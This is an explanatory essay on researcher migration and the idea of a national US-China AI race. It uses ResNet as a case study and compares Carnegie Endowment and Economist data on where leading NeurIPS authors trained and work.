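# Researcher migration, diaspora ties and the idea of a national AI race

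## What it would mean for AI progress to be national

Many AI researchers took their first degree in one country and work in another, some go back, and much of what they find is published in papers that anyone can read. This does not fit neatly with how governments, companies and newspapers often describe AI development, as a race between nations, above all the United States and China. Before asking which country is ahead, it helps to ask what would make a piece of AI research American or Chinese. ResNet, a neural network design from 2015, is a useful test case because it is famous and hard to assign to one country.

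Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun designed ResNet, short for "residual network", at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and by 2015 researchers knew that deeper stacks tended to recognize images better, but only up to a point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, showed that an ordinary network of 34 layers did worse than one of 18, even on the images it had trained on. The deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let its extra layers pass everything through unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

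They fixed this by adding a shortcut around each block of layers. If *x* is the block's input and *H(x)* is the desired output, the layers learn only the difference, *F(x) = H(x) − x*, and the shortcut adds *x* back at the end. If a block has nothing useful to add, training can push *F* toward zero, so *x* passes through almost unchanged. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had a lower error rate than the 18-layer one (25.0% against 27.9%). A combination of such networks, the deepest with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet contest, then a leading competition in image recognition.

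Residual connections spread very widely. Kaiming He's academic homepage, *Kaiming He 何恺明*, lists Transformers (the design behind ChatGPT) and the protein-structure system AlphaFold among the models that use them. *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Nature*, ranks the paper that introduced them first. *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo* (Bela) puts its citation count between 103,756 and 254,074, depending on the database. The high count is partly luck. In MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), the analyst Matt Sheehan points out that the paper made one addition to an already common method, so others could adopt it easily.

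### Four senses of "national"

One way to assign ResNet to a country is by where the researchers did the work, which makes it Chinese. The Future Science Prize's *2023 The Mathematics and Computer Science Prize Laureate* page places the research in Beijing between 2012 and 2016. According to CUHK, the Hong Kong university where Kaiming He took his doctorate, the prize goes only to work that scientists completed mainly in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan.

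Location only accounts for the last step, though. The team trained its networks on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li had started in the United States. It used graphics chips, according to *GPUs Help Microsoft Build Record-Breaking Image Recognition System* (2015) by NVIDIA, an American chip company. Shortcuts also predated the team's work. Kaiming He and colleagues discuss "highway networks", a design with adjustable shortcuts that Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had published earlier the same year, and note that it had not shown gains at more than 100 layers. Schmidhuber's *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025) gives a timeline of the idea, and its title suggests that the question is still open.

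ResNet is again Chinese if judged by origin, meaning where its researchers come from. Talent studies usually use the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for nationality. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang do this in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, presumably because academics list their degrees publicly but seldom their citizenship. The measure is rough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was born in the Soviet Union but would count as Canadian because he took his first degree in Toronto. The measure works well for the four ResNet authors. All of them took their first degrees in mainland China, and Sheehan found no sign that any had lived or worked outside the country before the paper, counting Hong Kong as part of China.

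But researchers move, and a claim based on their origin extends to the work they do elsewhere. Kaiming He joined Facebook's research group in California in 2016 and MIT in 2024, and now also works part-time for Google DeepMind. Sun, who has since died, went with Zhang to Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company. Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving firm in Beijing. Zhang is now chief scientist of StepFun, a Chinese startup that builds large language models, according to Gasgoo's *Personnel Changes*. A paper that Kaiming He writes at MIT counts as American in a table that sorts papers by location and as Chinese in one that sorts them by origin.

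ResNet is American if nationality depends on who owns and controls the result. Microsoft employed the team, announced the contest win as its own, and was already using the work to improve Project Oxford, a set of tools for developers. American writers sometimes use this to argue that ResNet shouldn't count as a Chinese achievement. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, a student commentary in The Stanford Review, includes ResNet among the few Chinese papers of the period that mattered, but adds that these came from Microsoft.

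Owning a laboratory gives a company only limited control over its research. Microsoft could decide whether to publish and whether to keep a laboratory in Beijing, but it could not make the researchers stay, and all four had left by 2019. Sheehan also asks what would have happened if Washington had forced Microsoft to close the laboratory in 2012. The team might have moved to headquarters near Seattle and published ResNet from there. It might also have gone to Baidu, which opened its own deep learning institute in 2013, or to a government or military laboratory that didn't usually publish its work. He doesn't claim to know which, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The question has since become less hypothetical. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window open* (2026) reports that Microsoft once considered leaving China unthinkable but has spent five years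 pulling back.

That leaves exclusion, meaning whether the holder of a result can keep other countries from using it. By this test, ResNet belongs to nobody. The team put the paper online right after the contest, followed by He's *Deep Residual Networks* (2016), a public code repository whose license lets anyone reuse the contents. Other programmers copied the trained networks into their own tools, according to a software listing on Ecosyste.ms. By 2017 DeepMind had built the technique into AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system. Sheehan thinks any head start Microsoft had was probably short. Welch and Schneider (2023) made the point more generally in *AI’s Regulatory Future*, where they introduced an interview on US-China research by saying that the best results would still be on the internet if Americans stopped collaborating with China.

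ResNet is the easy case for that argument, because the idea fits in one line of algebra and its owner let the team give it away. But the companies with the strongest models in 2026 keep the trained parameters and much of their training methods secret, which does exclude other people, at least for a while.

### The race framing

*Race framing* describes AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. The White House's AI plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens by describing the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. By contrast, Chinese Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that same month that AI risked becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed an international organization for cooperation. Cooperation is not the whole of Chinese policy, however, since Xi Jinping had told the Politburo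 three months earlier to pursue self-reliance in AI. Journalists also use the race framing as background. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, begins with the two countries vying for dominance.

A national AI race has a prize only if a country can keep others from using its advances, or stay ahead long enough for the lead to matter. Most of the statistics people quote about the race cover researchers' location and origin, because those can be counted. A country could come first on both and still have nothing its rival lacks. It could also rank low on origin and have a large advantage, if it attracts other countries' graduates and its companies keep their secrets.

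### Terms for people and knowledge that move

A *stock* is how many researchers are in a country at one time, and a *flow* is how many move in or out during a period. Writers often confuse the two. The Carnegie Endowment reports a "balance of talent flows" of 30 to 1 between the United States and China in 2025. This figure is actually a ratio of two stocks, because it compares researchers of Chinese origin who work in the United States with researchers of American origin who work in China. A professor who arrived in 1995 counts as much as a student who arrived last autumn. The Straits Times treated the figure as a flow, describing it in terms of how many people had "made the opposite journey".

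A *diaspora* consists of people who live outside their country of origin and keep ties to it. In June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers for Meta's new Superintelligence Lab. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a company memo reported by Metz and Tan in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. Birthplaces indicate how many people could have ties to a country, but not whether they do or how strong those ties are. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed an earlier group of Chinese researchers in the United States and found that most had stayed.

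*Return migration* is moving back to the country of origin after study or work abroad. *Brain circulation* is the wider pattern in which skilled people and their ideas go back and forth, as opposed to a one-way loss. Jiang Daxin, the head of StepFun, is an example of both. According to Tech Buzz China's *JIANG Daxin (姜大昕)* (2026), Jiang took a doctorate at Buffalo in New York State, taught in Singapore, and joined Microsoft Research Asia in 2007. According to The Wire China's *China's AI Industry*, Jiang spent more than 16 years with Microsoft there, then co-founded a Chinese company whose chief scientist is one of the ResNet authors. It is hard to say whether the United States lost or gained by this, though Microsoft benefited from Jiang's work during those years.

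A *knowledge spillover* is knowledge that one group produces and others use without paying its full cost. Microsoft paid for the search that led to ResNet, and Facebook and DeepMind learned the result by reading a paper. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly between people who work together. Microsoft says the ResNet team spent months trying different ways to add layers, with a lot of trial and error. The paper describes the design that worked, but an employer who hires someone from the team also gets their memory of the failed attempts.

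A closed border affects tacit knowledge and published knowledge differently. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a scholar at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that elite researchers and founders may still have the connections to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers move less, and "what stops moving is the tacit layer". This forecast is plausible, though papers would still cross the border.

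### What goes into a frontier model

The *frontier* is the most capable AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. Building a frontier model takes researchers, chips, data and money. ResNet needed the same things on a small scale: four researchers, some graphics chips, 1.28 million labelled photographs and a corporate budget. Some of these resources cross borders much more easily than others.

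Chips are the easiest input to stop at a border because they are physical goods, only a few companies make the best ones, and customs officers can count them. Zhang's career shows how access to them has changed since 2015. The ResNet team in Beijing could train on NVIDIA's chips. StepFun works under American export controls and, according to LabIndex, leads an alliance with Huawei and other Chinese chip designers to get models running on domestic hardware.

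Researchers who move between countries take tacit knowledge with them. Governments can slow this movement by denying visas, but a researcher whom one country turns away can still do research elsewhere. Data is harder to restrict. ImageNet was free to download, and companies train language models largely on text from the public web, which is much the same for a company in Shanghai as for one in San Francisco. Companies can more easily guard what they learn from their own users.

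Money can also cross borders when governments allow it, but it is increasingly tied to particular countries. StepFun raised over 5 billion yuan (about $719 million) in January 2026. *StepFun Secures Record 5-Billion-Yuan Funding, Appoints New Chairman* (Zhu, 2026) lists state-owned investors alongside the internet company Tencent.

Published ideas, such as the residual connection, cross borders most easily, and so do finished models if their makers release them. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Whoever downloads it gets what the developer's researchers, chips, data and money produced, but not the ability to build the next model.

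### Why the evidence is mostly about two countries

Most of the research on these questions concerns the United States and China, partly because about three quarters of the leading researchers in the Carnegie Endowment sample work in one of those countries, and the two build most of the models at or near the frontier. The race framing also contributes, since think tanks study the rivalry that governments worry about.

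Other diasporas in AI are large too. Pushmeet Kohli earned his first degree in India and his doctorate in England, and is now a vice president at Google DeepMind. The company is based in London and has an American owner, so it is hard to assign to one country, like Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Clément Farabet, another DeepMind vice president, earned his doctorate in France and worked at New York University. In Canada, Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in deep learning, at the University of Toronto in 2012, and all three were soon working for Google.

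Canadians might reasonably complain about that, and some do, but few people in Washington treat a Canadian engineer in California as a security risk. Findings about Chinese researchers therefore mix the ordinary effects of migration with the effects of hostility between two governments. Evidence on the Indian, Canadian and European diasporas could help separate them, but there is much less of it.

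## Three views of the AI race

People with different views of the AI race would disagree about a researcher who took a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in California and now works for an American AI company. Some would see an asset that the United States has won from China, or a security risk that it has let in. Others would see an ordinary career in a field where borders have never mattered much. Still others think that such careers used to be ordinary but are becoming rarer, because governments have started to believe in the race and act on it.

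Each view rests on a few premises, most of them factual claims that could turn out to be wrong. Few writers hold one view in its pure form, and some of the best-known critics of race framing accept more of it than the titles of their papers suggest.

### AI as a contest between nations

The US government holds this view officially. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the officials who signed the introduction recall the space race and call it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Their case has three premises:

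1. States have authority over the companies and chips that AI needs. America and its close allies, the White House writes, hold "near-monopolies on many critical components" of chip manufacturing.
2. A lead brings economic and military power. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", according to the plan, and will reap the benefits.
3. Talent decides who leads. A bipartisan congressional report from 2023, which the legal and policy forum Just Security quotes, warned that China was gaining in "the race for global talent".

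If all three hold, AI researchers are a national asset, and a government should care where they live and whom they work for.

OpenAI made a similar case in March 2025, in response to the administration's request for comments on the coming plan. It wanted policies to ensure that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevailed over authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

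Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most ambitious case that a lead in AI brings power. His widely read June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. He argued that such systems could also do AI research. Each generation would then help build the next one faster, and a lead of a few months might grow into one that no rival could close. He concluded that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy.

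Aschenbrenner also argued for racing on safety grounds. Unlike a country that is level with its rival, one that is well ahead can slow down to make its systems safe without falling behind. Washington could also use what he called "a healthy lead" to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

The premise about talent gets much less attention in these documents. The White House plan has a section on training electricians, air-conditioning technicians and other workers for data centers. It has one bullet point on recruiting leading AI researchers, and that point covers only federal agencies.

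People who accept all three premises still disagree about what to do with foreign researchers. Some want to attract as many as possible. Just Security calls the plan's silence on skilled immigration "a critical omission", because about half of the PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Others would rather keep foreign researchers out, or at least away from sensitive work. They reason that anyone who learns to train a frontier model in San Francisco can later do it in Hangzhou. The Stanford Review commentary *We Trained China's AI Researchers* makes that complaint in its title. The White House didn't take a side. It proposed measures to counter insider threats at AI companies and protect technology in universities, but nothing on visas. Just Security attributes this to politics, since skilled immigration divides technology executives from the president's base.

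The two camps make different assumptions about what researchers will do. Attracting researchers is worthwhile if most of them stay, even when a few leave with something valuable, but it may not be if the most knowledgeable ones leave.

Chinese officials also treat AI as a matter of national power. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, collects later statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and that China must master high-end chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen, writing in the *People's Daily*, called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". China's ambassador to the United Nations complained in 2023 of "a certain developed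 country" that sought technological hegemony and built "exclusive small clubs". Much of this is defensive, and a government could want to stop depending on American suppliers without wanting to reach AGI first.

#### What would count as winning

People who hold this view also disagree about what winning means. According to Transformer, some Biden administration officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, so they tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant the world ran on American technology rather than Chinese. Sacks sees a Chinese company that trains its models on American chips as a customer whose purchases count toward victory, whereas Aschenbrenner sees it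 as catching up.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that an AI race has no finish line. The space race had one, because everyone could see who reached the Moon. Military AI is a growing set of capabilities, so a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think officials who have one of these outcomes in mind should say so, but that officials may not have thought that far ahead.

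Aschenbrenner did consider how the race would end, but his plan depends on many things going right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists the plan's assumptions. The United States would have to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting a safety regime, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable harm. It would also have to want the safety regime, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

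The objection is compatible with a more modest version of the view, that a country can benefit from being ahead without ever winning. Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead is worth having, but in the same way as a lead in any competitive industry. If so, an AI researcher is about as much of a national asset as a good pharmaceutical chemist.

### AI as a shared enterprise

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, is the best-known critic of race framing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he writes that the story of a US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". Together with other critics, he offers roughly this argument:

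1. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and China isn't trying to win this one.
2. The race to AGI that does exist is between companies, most of them American.
3. Knowledge spreads quickly between companies and countries, so nobody keeps a lead for long.
4. Race talk makes AI less safe, and may produce the race it describes.

On this account, AI research is better described as an international field in which companies compete. Justin Sherman argued in an earlier essay for the think tank New America that talk of an arms race ignores how much the American and Chinese AI sectors depend on each other, according to a summary by HSToday, a homeland security news site.

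#### Whether China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, argue that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and that its leaders haven't made it a national priority. The government's main program, AI+, aims to get industries to use AI, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. On AGI, the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt to build AGI.

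The critics also ask who benefits from the story. According to Transformer, which cites *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of public dollars in 2017, saying that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official came to see this as a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers. These interests are a reason to check the story carefully, but a story that companies profit from can still be true. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the think tanks it credits with shaping Biden's policy.

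CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society, but rejects the inference that China has played down AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Abiri, a critic of race framing, nevertheless thinks that Party leaders treat AI as "a zero-sum contest for national survival", but cautions that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from its public messages and rules.

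Abiri and Ó hÉigeartaigh can both be right, because they are asking about different contests. There is fairly good evidence that Beijing has not organized a national sprint to AGI, and also that it sees AI as part of a struggle for power with the United States. Whether China is "racing" depends on which of these contests the word refers to.

#### Why Scharre rejects the term "arms race"

Paul Scharre, an American defense analyst often cited as a critic of the race story, disputes the narrower claim that countries are in an arms race over military AI. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year, but in an arms race, two rival states react to each other by raising it more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes as much as 25 percent. Military AI fell far short of this. One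 estimate put Pentagon spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre puts the share at roughly 1 percent and describes an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race.

Some newer numbers look more like a race. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose about 31 percent a year, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Pentagon evidently counts less spending as AI than the estimate for 2020 did. But Wallace's test applies to a country's whole military budget, and a small item can grow very fast without changing the total much.

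Scharre does think that countries may be in a race to *adopt* AI, and that the stakes are high. He compares the situation to the industrial revolution. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. His view is close to the White House's premise that a lead brings power. In 2025 he co-wrote a commentary, which Abiri cites, in favor of policies to "enable continued AI dominance" for the United States. So Scharre objects to the term "arms race" and to rushing unsafe systems into service, but not to the idea that nations compete over AI.

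#### Abiri on short leads

Abiri sets aside the question of whether "race" is the right word. He asks whether the race, supposing it is real, gives governments a good reason to drop safety rules. He calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice": because each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than anything oversight could prevent, a country should win first and regulate afterwards. For this to make sense, three things have to be true:

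1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri rejects all three, but his argument against the first bears most directly on whether AI progress can be national. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Abiri attributes this to the falling cost of training, developers publishing much of their work, and researchers changing jobs. Contracts can forbid departing employees to share particular secrets, but not to use the general skill and judgment they learned on the job. A country that gives up safety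 rules for speed therefore takes on lasting risks for an advantage it will soon lose.

The benchmark figures are weaker evidence than they look. Arena votes measure which answers people like, so two models can score equally even if one is much better at difficult research. Abiri also cites MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the American lead shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. By then the best models were close to the maximum score, which left little room for any gap.

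Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, as Aschenbrenner expects it to once AI speeds up AI research. Arbel and Tokson doubt it. They argue that a lead would last only if the improvement were exponential, whereas technologies usually show diminishing returns, and that limits on hardware and electricity would slow progress. By their account, China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. But they are forecasting too, and nobody has yet seen AI-accelerated research run its course. It is also a separate question whether a country would fall behind if it kept its safety rules while its rival dropped them.

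Arbel and Tokson also argue that speeding up can help a rival. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors redirected their efforts toward it, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. If this is typical, secrecy gives a lead only limited protection, because rivals benefit just from learning that something can be done. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept their leads in some technologies for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, because these depend on factories and tacit manufacturing knowledge.

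#### Race talk that makes itself true

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety. They also noted that the rhetoric had some basis in fact, since companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions.

The more serious charge is that talk of a race creates one. If American officials believe China is racing, they may spend more and cut off its supply of chips. Officials in Beijing can't be sure this is only a precaution, so they may spend more too and build their own supply chain. American officials can then point to the Chinese response as proof that they were right. Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe. Arbel and Tokson borrow the word "hyperstition" for "a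 belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires". Rendall and colleagues likewise think China is not obviously racing now but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry from contributors to a Cambridge anthology.

The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Transformer offers one anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The order of events also weakens the critics' case. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, after the State Council had published its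 plan, so at least some of the talk of a race was a response to something China had done.

Critics who say both that the AI race is a fiction and that talk of a race makes it real need some idea of when it would stop being a fiction, and whether it already has.

#### Mixed origins, one employer

Defenders of the national view can fairly respond to the idea of a shared field by pointing out that a workforce drawn from many countries can still serve one state. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, relied on Enrico Fermi from Italy, Hans Bethe from Germany and many other Europeans, but their origins did not make the bomb a shared enterprise. The 11 immigrants whom Mark Zuckerberg named for Meta's Superintelligence Lab likewise work for an American company subject to American law.

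The same project included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs acted out of political conviction, and hostile governments have other ways to get secrets from people. But most knowledge that leaves an AI company leaves legally, when people publish or change jobs. A wartime weapons program could prevent that in ways a company in California can't.

This reply weakens a popular argument for the shared-enterprise view. The large number of Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories shows that the field is international in its origins, but not that the United States fails to control what they produce. Someone who thinks of researchers as a national asset will take the same number as evidence that America is winning.

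### A field that is splitting into two blocs

A third position takes its account of the past from the critics of race framing and its forecast from the people who promote it. Hardly anyone defends it under a name of its own, but its parts turn up on both sides:

1. AI research used to be largely shared. Researchers in both countries trained together, read the same papers and bought the same chips.
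2. Governments are now cutting those ties on purpose.
3. The ties are slow to grow back, and each cut makes the next one cheaper.

If this is right, the idea of a race was a poor description of AI in 2015, is a better one now, and will become more accurate as governments act on it. For example, once a Chinese company has learned to train models on Huawei's chips, further American restrictions harm it less, so Washington has less to bargain with.

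The White House's own plan is the clearest evidence that some of the cutting of ties is deliberate. Its aim is to turn America's advantage into "an enduring global alliance" and to export American chips and models to every country that joins. Allies would be expected to adopt American export controls, with the threat of tariffs against those that sell China what American companies can't. They would also coordinate protection measures "in basic research and higher education", so the restrictions would affect universities as well as trade. Xi's call for self-reliance suggests that some of the cutting is deliberate on the Chinese side too. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by Yujia He and Heeks, traces much of the cold-war language to this habit of treating AI as a security matter.

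This position implies that evidence about the race depends on the period studied. A study of researchers who graduated in 2015 and a study of this year's graduates could support opposite conclusions and both be correct.

Some developments run against the split, however. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and has allowed NVIDIA to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In spring 2026, Transformer reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI. American and Chinese companies also keep learning from each other. According to Arbel and Tokson, DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.

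Even a complete split would not amount to a race, because the two research communities might want different things. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, says that American companies are spending heavily on data centers to reach AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. A bloc is also not a nation. The American bloc depends on chips from Taiwan and on Dutch machines to make them, so a victory for it would belong to several countries. The most serious problem with using the two-bloc view to defend race framing seems to be that separation can make AI research less shared without making it national or giving it a finish line.

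### The questions that divide the views

Some of these disagreements won't yield to evidence about researchers. How soon AGI arrives, and whether a few months' lead would then be decisive, are questions about the technology. Five others are about people, knowledge and governments:

1. *Who moves?* Most of the views can explain a large stock of Chinese researchers in the United States. The flow tells more. If fewer new graduates come each year, that supports the idea of a split, even while the stock stays high.
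2. *Who returns, and with what?* The case for keeping foreign researchers out depends on valuable people going home with knowledge that China couldn't easily get otherwise. If most stay, or if the returnees bring back little that isn't already in print, the case for attracting them is stronger.
3. *Who works together?* Frequent joint papers would suggest a shared field. A fall in joint work between the two countries would suggest a split, but only if it exceeds the changes in their work with everyone else.
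4. *How fast do ideas spread?* Abiri's argument needs leads to last for months, and Aschenbrenner's needs a lead that a country can hold long enough to use. The answer may differ between a published idea, a trained model and the tacit knowledge of the people who built it.
5. *Can states stop any of it?* If they can't keep people and ideas from crossing borders, then authority over companies and chips gives them much less than the White House supposes. If they can, the shared field exists only as long as governments allow it to.

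## Where leading AI researchers come from and where they work

By the most widely used measure, more leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. The measure is authorship of papers at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a large annual meeting that accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo traced the careers of samples of these authors for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series at the Carnegie Endowment and published their study of the 2025 conference in September 2026.

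That conference accepted 5,823 papers, with 25,677 authors. MacroPolo's 2019 sample contained only 675 people, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but Ma and Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000. They found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the United States led, with 46% to China's 27%. China's lead is much larger by origin, since 57% of the 2025 authors took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States.

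Chinese graduates have also become more likely to work in China. In 2025, 69% of authors with a Chinese first degree worked there, up from 57% three years earlier. Ma and Yang call this share the retention rate, and it was 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe. They attribute the rise in China to a better job market there and tighter American visa rules. Both explanations are reasonable, but a count of where people work can't show how much each contributed.

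*The Economist*'s *China is winning the AI talent race*, published in March 2026, made its own count of the same conference using MacroPolo's method. It drew 600 papers at random and traced the education of their almost 4,000 authors.

| NeurIPS 2025 authors | Carnegie Endowment | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the United States | 13% | 12% |
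| Work in China | 41% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 34% | 32% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 69% | 68% |

The two counts agree on the order and on retention, but they differ by six points on Chinese origin. Some of that gap is probably chance. *The Economist* sampled papers instead of individuals, and co-authors have often studied in the same country, so 4,000 authors sampled this way give a less precise estimate than 4,000 picked separately. But the Carnegie figure is higher in each of the first four rows, which chance alone wouldn't easily produce. One possible reason is that *The Economist* included people in its total whose history it couldn't trace.

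Rankings of individual institutions are less reliable. The Carnegie Endowment ranks Peking University first for AI talent in 2025, a place Google held in 2022. AI World, a project with ties to a European think tank, looked at every accepted paper instead of a sample. It ranked Tsinghua University first, Google second and Peking University third, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

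### A smaller share of a much larger conference

The American share fell mostly because China added researchers faster, and the fall does not mean that researchers left the United States. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number of authors working in the United States rose by roughly 60%, while the number in China more than tripled.

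The Economist calculates that top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. That forecast is uncertain because the trend in shares depends on how fast each country adds authors, and China can't keep tripling its number of authors every three years for long.

How far the American share fell depends on which 2022 figures one starts from. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the Carnegie numbers as 46.4% for the United States and 27.1% for China. Other accounts of the 2022 conference give 42% and 28%, and the 28% appears in MIT Technology Review (2024). The cause of the difference isn't clear, but Ma and Yang may have reworked the older data when they took over the series. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) also gives a figure of 42%, but for the share of top researchers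 who worked outside their home country.

China's rise is 13 or 14 points with either starting figure. The American fall is 12 points with one and 8 with the other, so its size is unclear unless the starting figure is given.

### Home-trained in China, foreign-trained in America

The Carnegie figures also allow a rough calculation of where each country's researchers come from. In the sample, 57% took a first degree in China and 69% of those work there, so about 39% of the whole sample did both. Since 41% of the sample works in China, nearly all the researchers working there also took their first degree there. For the United States, 13% took a first degree there and 89% of those stayed to work, which is about 12% of the sample. That is roughly a third of the 34% who work in the United States, and the other two thirds took their first degree in another country.

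These results come from rounded percentages, so the small remainder in China could easily be twice or half as large. The American result is firmer because The Economist measured it directly. It found that about 35% of authors at American institutions had an American first degree and about 35% had a Chinese one.

"Home-trained" researchers, however, can include people who also trained abroad. Someone who studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Stanford and then returned to Beijing has a Chinese first degree and a job in China, so the calculation counts them the same as someone who never left. Even at DeepSeek, which has a reputation for hiring at home, only a little over half of the 356 researchers credited on its main papers have never held a position abroad, according to the Hoover Institution (2026).

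If every author worked in the country of their first degree, China would have 57% of them and the United States 13%. Migration changes these shares to 41% and 34%. Without it, American universities would presumably have trained more Americans, and companies would have opened more laboratories abroad, so the gap would be smaller than the one between 57% and 13%. Even so, the American side of any AI contest between the two nations depends heavily on researchers from China.

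#### Are more Chinese researchers going to America?

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese graduates' share of the researchers working in the United States rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reported this as a rise in "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States". That sounds as if a growing proportion of Chinese researchers were choosing America, but that proportion has fallen.

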